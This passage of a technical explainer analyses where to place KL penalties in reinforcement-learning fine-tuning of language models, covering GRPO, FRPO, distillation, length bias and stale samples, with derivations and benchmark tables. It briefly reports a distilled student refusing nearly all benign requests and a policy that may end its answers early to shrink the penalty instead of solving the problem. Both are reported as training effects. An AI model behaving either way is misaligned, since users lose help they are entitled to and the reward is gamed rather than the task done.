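Both forms remain noisier than a per-token loss. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the variance for a response of T tokens, assuming bounded log-ratios and score functions. The token-level estimate adds T bounded terms, so its variance can grow as T². In the sequence-level estimate, each term also contains a sum of up to T log-ratios, so the variance can grow as T⁴. These are worst cases, and log-ratios of opposite sign usually cancel much of the sum.

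A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives a compromise between the token-level estimate (γ = 0) and the full return-to-go (γ = 1). It multiplies the log-ratio s positions ahead by γ^s. In Fu and colleagues' small test problem, larger γ generally raised the variance, and with γ = 1 the policy drifted instead of moving steadily toward its target.

### Distilling a 70B model into an 8B one

The future part matters most when the policy is far from the reference. Tang and Munos tested such a case with on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes responses and is trained to match a larger teacher's probabilities on them. The teacher takes the place of π_ref, and there is no reward, so the KL is the whole objective.

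The teacher was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and the student an 8-billion-parameter one. The student trained on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, with four responses per gradient estimate. The tracked metric was the sequence-level KL.

Among the token-level losses, the one with coefficient δ lowered the KL steadily, while k3 as a loss lowered it only slightly. Weighting every token by the whole response's log-ratio lowered the KL faster than the best token-level loss, and the leave-one-out and return-to-go versions were faster still.

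A second experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same problems with a reward for correct answers. This time the policy stayed close to its reference. At β = 0.001, k3 as a loss and the token-level estimate with coefficient δ reached similar rewards at similar KLs. Tang and Munos attribute this to the forward and reverse KL being nearly equal when the two models are close.

The distillation result confirms that the full gradient is better at minimizing the sequence-level KL, from which it was derived. Tang and Munos didn't test whether the student solved more problems.

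### When the full gradient misleads

The sequence-level gradient favors first tokens after which the two models already agree, whether or not the reference would choose those tokens. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, call this the future agreement bias. They prove that, at each position, the full gradient equals a token-level reverse-KL gradient toward an altered reference:

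π_tilted(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp( −KL of the continuation after a ).

In the two-token example, the altered reference gives B a probability of 0.27 instead of 0.5. The alteration disappears once the policy also matches the reference after B. The bias therefore affects the path of training, but the KL is still lowest at the reference.

The route can be very long. Strauss and colleagues built a task in which the student must write only A's. The teacher almost always picks A, but if the first token is B, it picks A and B with equal probability from then on. The student starts out picking A and B with equal probability everywhere, so after a first B it already matches the teacher perfectly.

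With 15 tokens and a teacher that errs once in 10,000 choices, a first A leads to 14 more positions with a KL of 3.91 each, or 54.8 nats in total. The local part of the gradient on A's logit is −2.3, which would raise the logit. The future part is +13.7, so training lowers the probability of the correct first token. In Strauss and colleagues' experiment with a small Transformer, the model trained with the sequence-level objective put nearly all the probability on B early in training and recovered only after learning the later positions. Models trained with the token-level objectives quickly reached the teacher's success rate.

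Strauss and colleagues found a similar problem in a more realistic test, where they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student to match an 8-billion-parameter teacher on 6,000 requests, half harmful and half benign. The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests, but after sequence-level training the student refused nearly all of them. Token-level training moved the student's refusal rates toward the teacher's. The researchers attribute the excess refusals to the fact that refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models' predictions differ little once a refusal has begun.

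Results from other distillation experiments are mixed. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that both approaches work when student and teacher are close, but that the sequence-level version can be much worse when they are far apart. Wang and colleagues found the opposite ranking after modifying the sequence-level signal. They averaged each response's log-ratios with a discount of γ = 0.99 and normalized the averages within a group of responses. For three pairs of models, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 23.3% to 27.8%, from 34.1% to 45.1% and from 30.3% to 41.8%. In two further pairs, where the teacher reasoned in a different style from the student, ordinary token-level training collapsed and their method didn't. Without the discount, their method became unstable, and accuracy during training fell as responses grew longer.

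A KL penalty is easier to handle at the start of reinforcement learning than in distillation, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference. The future part is therefore zero at first and grows only where training has changed the policy. The penalty covers drift in later tokens, so avoiding prefixes that lead to drift is part of the objective. But this preference for agreement can also make the policy avoid a branch before it has learned how to use it.

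### Why β cancels in GRPO

A program could try to give GRPO the future part by subtracting β·D_i from the reward of response i. GRPO would then compute

A_i = ( R_i − β·D_i − group mean ) / group standard deviation.

Suppose every response in the group earns the same verifier reward, because all of them are correct or all are wrong. The reward then cancels in the numerator, leaving −β·(D_i − mean(D)). The standard deviation of the adjusted rewards is β·std(D). The advantage is

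A_i = −( D_i − mean(D) ) / std(D)

and β has disappeared. The group has become a pure ranking of responses by how far they lean away from the reference.

For example, if four correct responses have log-ratios D of 1, 2, 3 and 6 and β = 0.01, their penalties differ by at most 0.05, which is small next to the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Yet their normalized advantages are +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60, about as large as those in a group whose answers differ in quality. The advantages would be the same with β = 10.

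With β = 0 the same group would get advantages of zero, so even a very small penalty produces full-size advantages. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but it is too small to prevent this. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.019, about 19,000 times a typical constant of 10^−6.

Any other adjustment made before normalization has this effect. *Residual Advantage* (2026) describes GRPO training in which correct responses lose some reward if they are too long, so responses in an all-correct group can get different advantages because of length alone.

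Equal-reward groups are common when groups are small. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G responses are correct or all are incorrect is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For G = 5 this is 6% at p = 0.5 and 59% at p = 0.1 or 0.9. Easy and hard problems would therefore often produce updates that come only from the KL penalty.

The strength of these updates depends on the spread of D. On average, dividing by std(D) has the same effect as a penalty coefficient of 1/std(D). In the example, this coefficient is 0.53, or 53 times the chosen β. If the four values of D had a standard deviation of 0.1, it would be 10. The pull is therefore strongest when the responses differ little in drift, which is typical early in training.

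Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids the problem, because β then stays in the advantage.

### The objective behind group normalization

Yao and colleagues give a more general reason to keep the penalty out of GRPO's rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to equal the true values, p and √(p(1 − p)). The expected update is then

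E[ (R − p) / √(p(1 − p)) · ∇log π(y) ] = ∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇( 2·arcsin √p ).

The first step uses the policy gradient of p and the fact that the score function averages to zero. The second holds because the derivative of 2·arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore maximizes 2·arcsin √p, a nonlinear function of the pass rate p. Its slope is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01, so a small gain in pass rate counts about five times as much on a problem the policy solves 1% of the time as on one it solves half the time.

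Yao and colleagues take 2·arcsin √p − β·KL_seq as the objective that a regularized GRPO should follow. Its KL gradient has a constant weight of β. If the program instead subtracts the penalty before normalization, the expected update is

∇( p − β·KL_seq ) / σ, with σ² = p(1 − p) − 2β·Cov(R, D) + β²·Var(D).

Normalization now scales the penalty along with the reward, and σ depends on β. Yao and colleagues prove that this matches their objective only if the function of p is a straight line.

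Whether this is an error depends on the intended objective. For a single prompt, the update with the penalty in the reward points exactly along the gradient of p − β·KL_seq, the standard penalized objective. Normalization changes only each prompt's weight. In Yao and colleagues' objective, one nat of KL offsets β·√(p(1 − p)) of pass rate, so the penalty is relatively weaker on very easy and very hard problems. The same is true of GRPO's usual penalty in the loss.

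The curvature also depends on having a large group. For a group of G responses, the expected update is ∇p multiplied by the average group standard deviation and divided by p(1 − p). With G = 5, the size Yao and colleagues used, the multiplier barely varies:

| Pass rate p | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope in a very large group | 10.05 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| Slope in a group of 5 | 1.99 | 1.90 | 1.72 |

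The slope is much flatter in small groups because most groups on a hard problem contain no correct answer and add nothing to the update. With five responses, GRPO therefore follows nearly a straight line, and the mismatch caused by curvature is small. However, β still drops out in equal-reward groups. In a mixed group of five with a small β, normalization multiplies the penalty by 2.0 to 2.5, compared with 53 in the example of four correct answers.

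### Adding the penalty after normalization

Yao and colleagues' method, Future-KL Regularized Policy Optimization (FRPO), computes GRPO's advantage from the verifier rewards alone and subtracts the future penalty afterward:

A_{i,t} = ( R_i − mean(R) ) / std(R) − β · ( δ_{i,t} + δ_{i,t+1} + … + δ_{i,T} ).

The program treats the whole expression as a constant and uses it in the clipped PPO objective, so the importance weight applies to the penalty as well as the reward. The change takes about ten lines of code. It needs one cumulative sum, from the end of each response to the start, over log-ratios that the program already has. It needs no value model or extra pass through either network.

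If one response in a group of four is correct, its GRPO advantage is +1.73. If that response consists of tokens 1, 3 and 2 of the running example and β = 0.1, the advantages of the three tokens become 1.96, 1.99 and 1.76. The bonus for token 3, which the policy uses too rarely, also raises the advantage of token 1 before it, but not that of token 2 after it. If all four responses were correct, the GRPO part would be zero and the advantages would consist only of the penalty, still multiplied by β.

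Yao and colleagues also considered normalizing the penalized reward separately at each token position. They rejected this because responses differ in length, and only one or two in a small group may reach the later positions. That is too few for a reliable mean and standard deviation.

### FRPO on three Qwen3 models

Yao and colleagues compared FRPO with three versions of GRPO: one without a penalty, one with the penalty in the loss and one with it in the reward. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 billion, 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on about 12,000 mathematics problems. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Each group had five responses of up to 8,192 tokens, and β was 0.01 for FRPO.

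Their main measure is pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts has a 56% chance of passing, and one that solves it once in five has a 97% chance. The score therefore favors models that keep a variety of approaches, which is one purpose of a KL penalty, but it is a poor measure of how reliable a single answer is.

| pass@16 (%) | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
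|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.7B**, no KL | 78.6 | 25.8 | 16.8 | 69.7 | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| KL as loss | 77.1 | 27.2 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 54.9 | 46.4 |
| KL in reward | collapse | | | | | |
| FRPO | 85.3 | 27.0 | 20.3 | 74.5 | 59.1 | 47.2 |
| **4B**, no KL | 86.2 | 29.4 | 34.2 | 85.7 | 64.3 | 55.1 |
| KL as loss | 91.1 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 90.1 | 72.5 | 58.6 |
| KL in reward | collapse | | | | | |
| FRPO | 92.9 | 41.1 | 42.2 | 92.4 | 72.2 | 58.6 |
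| **30B**, no KL | 91.6 | 53.1 | 27.5 | 91.4 | 66.3 | 57.5 |
| KL as loss | 90.2 | 51.3 | 22.0 | 89.1 | 62.9 | 55.5 |
| KL in reward | collapse | | | | | |
| FRPO | 96.1 | 63.9 | 45.2 | 94.3 | 77.7 | 58.7 |

Putting the penalty in the reward made training collapse for all three models. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch with 2·arcsin √p, but with groups of five, the equal-reward groups are a more plausible cause. Normalizing without dividing by the standard deviation would separate the two explanations, but they didn't test this. Wang and colleagues' distillation runs offer some indirect support for the equal-reward explanation, since they include a collapse in which the group-normalized score consisted only of log-ratios.

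FRPO's advantage is clearest at 30 billion parameters, where it scored highest on all six benchmarks. It beat the penalty in the loss by 23 points on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, and by 15 points on OlympiadBench. The penalty in the loss was a weak baseline here, since it scored lower than no penalty on every benchmark. FRPO beat GRPO without a penalty by 1 to 18 points.

At 4 billion parameters, putting the penalty in the loss gave higher scores on both AIME sets, by 5.4 points in 2024 and 8.7 in 2025, and the two methods nearly tied on OlympiadBench and MinervaMath. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. At 1.7 billion parameters, FRPO scored higher on four benchmarks but 7 points lower on AMC23.

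Yao and colleagues also report mean@16, the share of the 16 answers that are correct. FRPO scored higher than the penalty in the loss on all six benchmarks at 30 billion parameters, and 1.3 to 3.6 points lower on all six at 4 billion. At 1.7 billion it scored higher on four, mostly by small margins.

The comparison has other limitations. Yao and colleagues list their baseline settings but give no β for the runs with the penalty in the loss, so it's unclear how carefully they tuned those runs. The standard deviations they report, roughly 2 to 5 points on the AIME sets, come from resampling the evaluation and don't capture differences between training runs. All the models belong to one family.

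Another experiment, at 1.7 billion parameters, replaced δ with k3 in FRPO's sum. The k3 version scored higher than the default on AIME24, AMC23 and MinervaMath and lower on the other three benchmarks. Yao and colleagues prefer δ because a sum of k3 values is never negative and so always pushes a token's weight down. Subtracting a rough baseline, the average token-level KL times the number of tokens left, made the k3 version worse on five of the six benchmarks. But the k3 version also uses k3 at the token's own position, where their formula has the plain log-ratio, so it repeats the error of putting k3 in the reward. The combination in the formula, δ for the current token and k3 for later ones, remains untested.

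## Response length

A KL penalty that sums log-ratios over tokens grows with response length. Suppose the policy drifts from the reference by an average of 0.01 nats per token, and β = 0.05. A 100-token response then has an expected total log-ratio of 1 nat, which lowers the reward by 0.05. A 4,000-token response has an expected total of 40 nats, which lowers the reward by 2.0. If a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty on the long response is twice the largest possible reward. The effect was negligible in early RLHF. For example, the same drift and β would give a penalty of only 0.012 on the 24-token continuations that Ziegler and colleagues trained on.

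With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy's total KL penalty is at most 1, because a policy identical to the reference has no penalty and a reward of at least 0. At β = 0.05, this limits the best policy's sequence-level KL to 20 nats, whatever the response length. That allows an average of 0.2 nats per token in a 100-token response but only 0.005 in a 4,000-token one. A fixed β therefore holds long responses much closer to the reference per token.

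### The incentive to stop early

With the penalty in the reward, each further token adds an expected penalty of β times the token-level KL at its position, which is never negative. In the example, the penalty averages 0.0005 per token, so 1,000 more tokens add 0.5. Generating them increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points. The incentive to stop is strongest on hard problems, where a long attempt often fails anyway.

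*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same danger for a flat negative reward per step. The model may end its response early to limit the total penalty instead of solving the problem, and no single penalty per step suits problems that need answers of different lengths. With a KL penalty, the policy can also reduce the total by staying closer to the reference. Stopping early also adds a penalty of its own. If the reference ends the text at some point only once in 1,000 times and the policy always does, the log-ratio there is 6.91, which equals the drift over 691 further tokens at 0.01 per token. Stopping early therefore lowers the total penalty only when a long continuation remains.

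Discounting later rewards makes the imbalance worse. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) points out that the learning signal for early tokens then mainly reflects later KL penalties rather than the final score, especially in long texts. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, a score of 1 at the end of a 4,000-token response is worth 0.018 at the first token, while the expected penalties, which occur throughout the response, are worth 0.49.

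A per-token loss doesn't account for later tokens, so it doesn't create this incentive. It does restrain length more directly, because at every position its gradient pulls the probability of the end-of-text token toward the reference model's.

### Measured lengths

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured response lengths with the penalty in the reward. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO to answer general questions (WebGPT), answer technical questions (Stack) and hold conversations (RLCD). The table gives the average number of tokens per response.

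| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Learned reward model, β = 0.04 | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Learned reward model, β = 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Reward for length only, with penalty | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Reward for length only, no penalty | 167 | 248 | 163 |

On WebGPT, tripling β removed 110 of the 130 tokens that training had added. It made little difference on Stack or RLCD, and Stack responses were already near the length limit before training. The last two rows come from runs that replaced the reward model with a score for closeness to a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Without the penalty, responses were much longer on WebGPT and RLCD, and on RLCD they overshot the target by 43 tokens.

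Based on these numbers, a penalty in the reward can shorten responses, but the numbers don't isolate the effect of penalizing each extra token. The reward models favored long answers, so any constraint that kept the policy near its starting point would also have limited length. In every run, responses were still longer than before training.

Yao and colleagues report a result in the other direction. FRPO penalizes each token for the later log-ratios, which gives the model the same incentive to stop early, yet in their sample solutions the FRPO model usually wrote longer responses than a model with only the per-token penalty. They present this as an observation from case studies and give no average lengths. Longer responses are compatible with the incentive to stop early, because their β was only 0.01 and FRPO adds the penalty after group normalization. At a drift of 0.01 per token, the penalty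 on a 4,000-token response would be 0.4. In a group of five with mixed results, the normalized advantages of a correct and a wrong response differ by at least 2, so a modest gain in accuracy from longer reasoning could outweigh the penalty.

### Why β doesn't transfer between placements

*DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04 with the KL penalty in the loss. If the penalty were in the reward instead, the same β would give a 4,000-token response a penalty of 1.6 at the drift assumed here. Reducing β to 0.00125 would lower that to 0.05, the penalty for a 100-token response at β = 0.05.

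The difference between placing the KL penalty in the reward and in the loss comes from later tokens, whose penalties count only in the reward placement. These penalties change the expected update for a token only when that token affects them. A decision to continue or stop always does, provided the policy has drifted from the reference in the text that follows. GRPO's division by response length does not cause the difference, because it applies to the reward term as well. At each position, the KL gradient therefore keeps the same weight relative to the reward, however long the response is.

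Suppose two correct responses to a prompt have 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, both with a drift of 0.01 per token, and β = 0.05. With the total penalty in the reward, their rewards are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 1 − 2 = −1. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of +0.75 and −0.75, which apply to every token. With the penalty in the loss, the reward advantages are zero, and k2 gives each token a coefficient of β·δ. At this drift a typical log-ratio δ is about 0.14, so a typical coefficient is 0.007, about a hundred times smaller than 0.75, and its sign varies from token to token. Putting the penalty in the reward therefore strongly favors the short response, while putting it in the loss makes small corrections to both responses toward the reference.

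Response length complicates comparisons between placements of the KL penalty at equal β. Shah and colleagues trained with both placements at the same values of β, from 0.05 to 1, and with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. Two of their runs with the same β can therefore differ in the strength of the penalty as well as its placement.

### Four ways to average over tokens

A training program has to combine thousands of per-token terms into one loss. The table shows the weight of one token under each scheme for doing this. The example batch has two responses, with 100 and 4,000 tokens, and the program allows at most 4,096 tokens per response. When the KL penalty is in the loss, the same weight multiplies the token's reward term and its KL term.

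| Scheme | Token in the short response | Token in the long response | Long response's share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens, mean over responses | 1/2 | 1/2 | 98% |
| Divide by each response's length (original GRPO) | 1/200 | 1/8,000 | 50% |
| Divide by a constant (Dr. GRPO) | 1/8,192 | 1/8,192 | 98% |
| Mean over all tokens in the batch (DAPO) | 1/4,100 | 1/4,100 | 98% |

Only GRPO's original scheme gives tokens in the same batch different weights. In this example, each token in the long response has a fortieth of the weight of a token in the short one. If the long response is wrong and has an advantage of −0.58, each of its tokens gets a weighted advantage of −0.00007, compared with −0.0029 for a token in an equally wrong short response. The long response's KL terms shrink by the same factor.

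Dividing the sum by a constant changes only the overall size of the gradient. DAPO, a 2025 training system for language models, instead averages over all tokens in the batch, as Shah and colleagues did in their experiments. The number of tokens varies from batch to batch, so a token counts for less when the other responses are long. This variation is small in large batches, but every token's weight still falls if responses lengthen during training.

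A method's name doesn't show which scheme a run used. *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a documentation page for the open-source training library verl, lists the mean over all tokens as the default, and verl's GRPO example scripts use it. The page warns that GRPO's original scheme may be unstable with long reasoning.

The reward and KL terms also need the same divisor. Suppose a program divides the reward term by 4,096 but averages the KL over each response's own tokens. For a 4,000-token response, the KL then has about the intended weight relative to the reward. For a 100-token response, it has 41 times that weight. Such a program would regularize short responses much more strongly than long ones, even though β is the same for both.

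### Length bias in GRPO

Dividing by the length also changes what the reward term optimizes. The program multiplies the score function of the whole response by A/T, where A is its advantage and T its length. If the group's mean and standard deviation are treated as constants, the expected update increases the average of A/T instead of the average of A. With A = +1 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones, the lengths of 100 and 4,000 give:

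| | 100 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.01 | +0.00025 |
| Wrong | −0.01 | −0.00025 |

Dividing by response length favors shorter responses among correct ones and longer responses among wrong ones, whose negative advantage it shrinks more. These effects push the average length in opposite directions, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether responses will get longer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of generated tokens, instead of the response length, and drops the division by the group's standard deviation. They found the same length bias in the PPO code of five open-source projects, even though the PPO formula doesn't divide by response length. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where averaging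 over length is harmless because every text block has the same length.

They tested the change on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, training it on competition mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Response length rose at first with both methods. With GRPO, it kept rising after the reward had stopped improving much, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On the test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was similar. A model based on Llama-3.2-3B, with extra pretraining on mathematics, showed the same difference in length.

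The result supports the predicted effect on wrong answers, but Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) adds evidence from another training method, F-ISFT, which produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect responses than when trained only on correct ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) still recommends Dr. GRPO when responses lengthen but accuracy doesn't improve.

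Liu, Chen and colleagues set β to zero throughout, so their experiments concern only the reward term. Dividing by T also affects the KL term. The score function averages to zero only if its multiplier doesn't depend on the sampled token, and 1/T does, because the end-of-text token determines T. Suppose a policy either stops immediately or writes one more token and then stops, with probability 0.5 each, so that T is 1 or 2. The score function for the stop logit averages zero before dividing by T and 0.125 after. The division therefore makes k1 as a loss push the policy toward longer responses, when it would otherwise have no effect on average. k2 and k3 don't have this constant push, since their coefficients are zero wherever the policy and the reference agree.

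### Noise in long sums

The assumed drift also determines roughly how much the log-ratios vary. When the two models are close, the KL is about half the average of δ². A token-level KL of 0.01 therefore implies an average δ² of 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the log-ratios at different positions are roughly independent, their variances add up, and the standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of the length:

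| Tokens | 100 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum of log-ratios (nats) | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Standard deviation of the sum (nats) | 1.4 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| Penalty at β = 0.05 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 2.00 ± 0.45 |

Assuming independence makes the estimate wrong only to the extent that the token-level KLs vary between responses or depend on earlier log-ratios. This is because the difference between δ_t and the token-level KL has mean zero given the prefix, so these differences are uncorrelated between positions.

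The relative error falls with length, from 140% of the expected sum at 100 tokens to 22% at 4,000. But the absolute error matters more for training, because the sum is multiplied by β and subtracted from a reward between 0 and 1. If a correct and a wrong response each have 4,000 tokens and the same expected drift, the difference between their penalties has a standard deviation of 0.63 at β = 0.05. The wrong response then ends up with the higher penalized reward about 6% of the time, compared with about 21% at β = 0.1.

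The return-to-go reduces the noise for later tokens, but at the first token the standard deviation is still the full 8.9 nats, about 63 times the 0.14 of a per-token loss. FRPO has the same problem. Using k3 for the later tokens, as in Yao and colleagues' formula for that estimate, would reduce the noise when the drift is this small. If the log-ratios are approximately normal, the sum of 4,000 k3 values has a standard deviation of about 0.9 nats, a tenth of that for k1. Rare tokens with a large r would remove much of this advantage. Importance weights for whole responses grow noisier with length for a similar reason.

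### Which tokens to count

The sum should cover exactly the tokens the policy sampled. Yao and colleagues use a mask to exclude the prompt and padding from their sums.

The policy doesn't generate the prompt, so the log-ratios of prompt tokens don't estimate the KL. Padding tokens bring the responses in a batch to equal length, and including their log-ratios makes the penalty depend on the longest response in the batch. Suppose a 100-token response has a total log-ratio of 1 nat and is followed by 3,900 padding tokens. If the padding log-ratios average 0.01, including them raises the total to 40 nats. If the program sets them to zero but still counts those positions in the average, the reported KL per token drops from 0.01 to 0.00025.

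The sum should include the end-of-text token, because the policy sampled it. Suppose the reference ends the text with probability 0.0025 at each position, for an average length of 400 tokens, and the policy does so with probability 0.005, for an average of 200. The two models are otherwise identical. Each token that continues the text has a log-ratio of −0.0025, since the policy is slightly less likely to continue, and the end-of-text token has a log-ratio of log 2, or 0.69. An average response from the policy contains 199 continuing tokens and one end-of-text token, so the sequence-level KL is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats.

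If the mask leaves out the end-of-text token, the average sum is −0.50 instead of 0.19. This turns the reward's penalty for shortening responses into a bonus. A response that reaches the maximum length has no end-of-text token, so its sum ends with the last token the policy sampled.

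## Stale samples

Reverse KL is an average over the current policy's own tokens, and the derivations so far assumed that the sampled tokens came from that policy. PPO-style training makes several updates on each batch, so this assumption holds at most for the first. The later updates use tokens from an older policy, π_old. This happens even in a single pass if the batch is split into parts. For example, if a program divides 1,024 responses into four parts and updates the policy after each, the last three parts are stale by the time it reaches them.

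Large training runs often generate responses on one set of machines while another set updates the policy. This asynchronous setup avoids waiting, but the responses can come from a policy that is several updates old.

The third cause is numerical. Programs often generate text with a separate engine built for speed, such as vLLM, whose arithmetic differs slightly from the training code's. If the difference in each token's log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.01, one token's probability is off by about 1%, which hardly matters. But if the errors are independent, their sum over 4,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.63, so the two programs' probabilities for the whole response can easily differ by a factor of 1.9. This error is easy to check for at the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference and any nonzero δ is numerical error.

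### Biased values and biased gradients

Suppose the policy in the running example has already taken a few steps on a batch. The tokens came from an earlier version, which was closer to the reference:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| π_old (wrote the tokens) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| π (current policy) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| w = π / π_old | 1.167 | 0.829 | 0.200 |

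The true KL is still 0.119. Averaged over the stale tokens, k1 gives −0.026, even though KL can't be negative, and k3 gives 0.386. Both errors come mainly from token 3, which appears in the batch five times as often as the current policy would produce it. Multiplying each estimate by w before averaging gives 0.119 for both.

The gradients are also wrong. The table shows the average penalty gradient for the three logits, before multiplying by β:

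| Penalty | Gradient on stale tokens |
|---|---|
| Correct reverse-KL gradient | (0.152, −0.128, −0.024) |
| k2 as loss | (0.220, −0.105, −0.115) |
| k3 as loss (GRPO) | (0.459, −0.013, −0.446) |
| k1 as loss | (−0.100, 0.060, 0.040) |
| k1 in reward, with PPO's weight | (0.070, −0.062, −0.008) |
| w · k3 as loss | (0.152, −0.128, −0.024) |

The row for k1 as loss shows a new failure caused by stale samples. On fresh samples, this loss only adds noise because the score function averages to zero. On stale samples, the score function averages to π_old − π, the negative gradient of KL(π_old‖π), so gradient descent moves the policy away from the one that generated the batch. Here it raises the logit of token 1, whose probability has already risen from 0.60 to 0.70.

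### What a penalty in the reward inherits

When the penalty is in the reward, PPO applies its importance weight w to the penalty without extra code. The program subtracts β·δ_old from each token's reward, where δ_old = log π_old − log π_ref, so the fixed advantage A already contains the penalty. Where clipping is inactive, the gradient of PPO's objective is w·A·∇log π, so w multiplies the penalty along with the rest of A.

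Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both describe this inheritance. The weight corrects for which tokens are in the batch, but the penalty itself remains out of date, because δ_old describes the policy at sampling time. The current log-ratio is δ = δ_old + log w. Leaving out log w changes the average penalty gradient to

E[ δ_old · ∇log π ] = ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π‖π_old)

where the average is over the current policy. In the example this has the right signs but only about half the correct size for the first two logits, and a third for token 3. The error is most visible on the first batch of training. There π_old equals π_ref, so every δ_old is zero and the penalty is absent for the whole batch, however many updates the program makes. The next batch brings the penalty up to date.

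### The missing weight in GRPO

GRPO computes its advantage from the rewards alone and adds the penalty as a separate term. Where clipping is inactive, a token contributes this gradient to the loss:

−w · A · ∇log π + β · (1 − r) · ∇log π.

The penalty part lacks the weight that the reward part has. Zhang and colleagues point out that, because of this mismatch, the resulting gradient isn't, in general, that of the intended objective. Liu and colleagues find the same omission in implementations of KL losses generally.

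The mistake did not change the size of the penalty in the *DeepSeekMath* run, which took one update per round of sampling, so w was 1. It matters when a program reuses batches or samples asynchronously. Without the weight, the penalty is too strong on tokens that have become rarer since sampling, where w is below 1, and too weak on tokens that have become more common. This adds to the imbalance of k3 as a loss, which already pulls hard on underused tokens and weakly on overused ones.

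Staleness also removes a limit on the pull. On fresh samples, the average pull on a neglected token can't exceed its reference probability, because the policy rarely samples it. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 1%, the policy gave it 0.1% at sampling time, and later updates have cut that to 0.001%. Its k3 coefficient is now −999, but the token still makes up 0.1% of the batch, so the average pull is about 1, which is 100 times the limit for fresh samples.

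### The corrected loss

Zhang and colleagues multiply the KL estimate at each token by the missing weight:

loss = (1/T) · Σ_t [ −min( w_t · A, clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) + β · w_t · ( r_t − 1 − log r_t ) ].

For a given prefix, averaging w·k3 over tokens from π_old equals averaging k3 over tokens from π, so the value is correct. To find the gradient, note that w·r = π_ref/π_old, which contains only frozen quantities. Therefore

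w · k3 = w · δ − w + π_ref/π_old.

The last term has no gradient. The gradient of w is w·∇log π, and that of δ is ∇log π, so

∇(w · k3) = w · (δ + 1) · ∇log π − w · ∇log π = w · δ · ∇log π.

The average gradient over stale tokens is the reverse-KL gradient at that prefix. The coefficient on the neglected token above shrinks from −999 to wδ = 0.01 × (−6.9) ≈ −0.07. As on fresh samples, this holds only if gradient flows through w. If w is treated as a constant, the average is still k3's forward-KL gradient.

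In the expression for w·k3, the last two terms, π_ref/π_old − w, estimate the mass correction in the unnormalized KL, the divergence that Zhang and colleagues identify with k3. The correction and its gradient are zero for ordinary probabilities, so w·k1 would also give the correct gradient on average. But the coefficient in its gradient is w·(δ + 1), and the 1 adds noise. In the example, including the mass correction cuts the variance of a single-token gradient for the first logit by a factor of 64, from 0.164 with w·k1 to 0.0026 with w·k3.

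### Regularized Policy Gradient

Zhang and colleagues build a training method, Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG), on these weighted losses. It uses the sampling policy as the reference, so π_ref is π_old and r = 1/w. The reverse-KL loss for one sample with reward R becomes

−w · R + β · ( w · log w − w )

and its gradient is −w·(R − β·log w)·∇log π. A second version computes that coefficient first, holds it fixed and multiplies it by log π, which gives the same gradient. The forward-KL version has the coefficient w·R − β·(w − 1) instead.

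Because the reference is the sampling policy, the penalty limits recent drift rather than total drift from the starting model. The program resets π_old to the current policy after a fixed number of updates, or when a moving average of the token-level KL exceeds a target. It can store the log-probabilities from π_old, so it needs only one model in memory during updates.

After subtracting a baseline and the KL term from the reward, RPG also clips w to between 0.8 and 1.28 in the usual way. When the advantage is negative, it adds another limit, which removes the gradient once w exceeds a constant c greater than 1. Without this limit, a bad token whose probability had risen sharply would produce a very large update.

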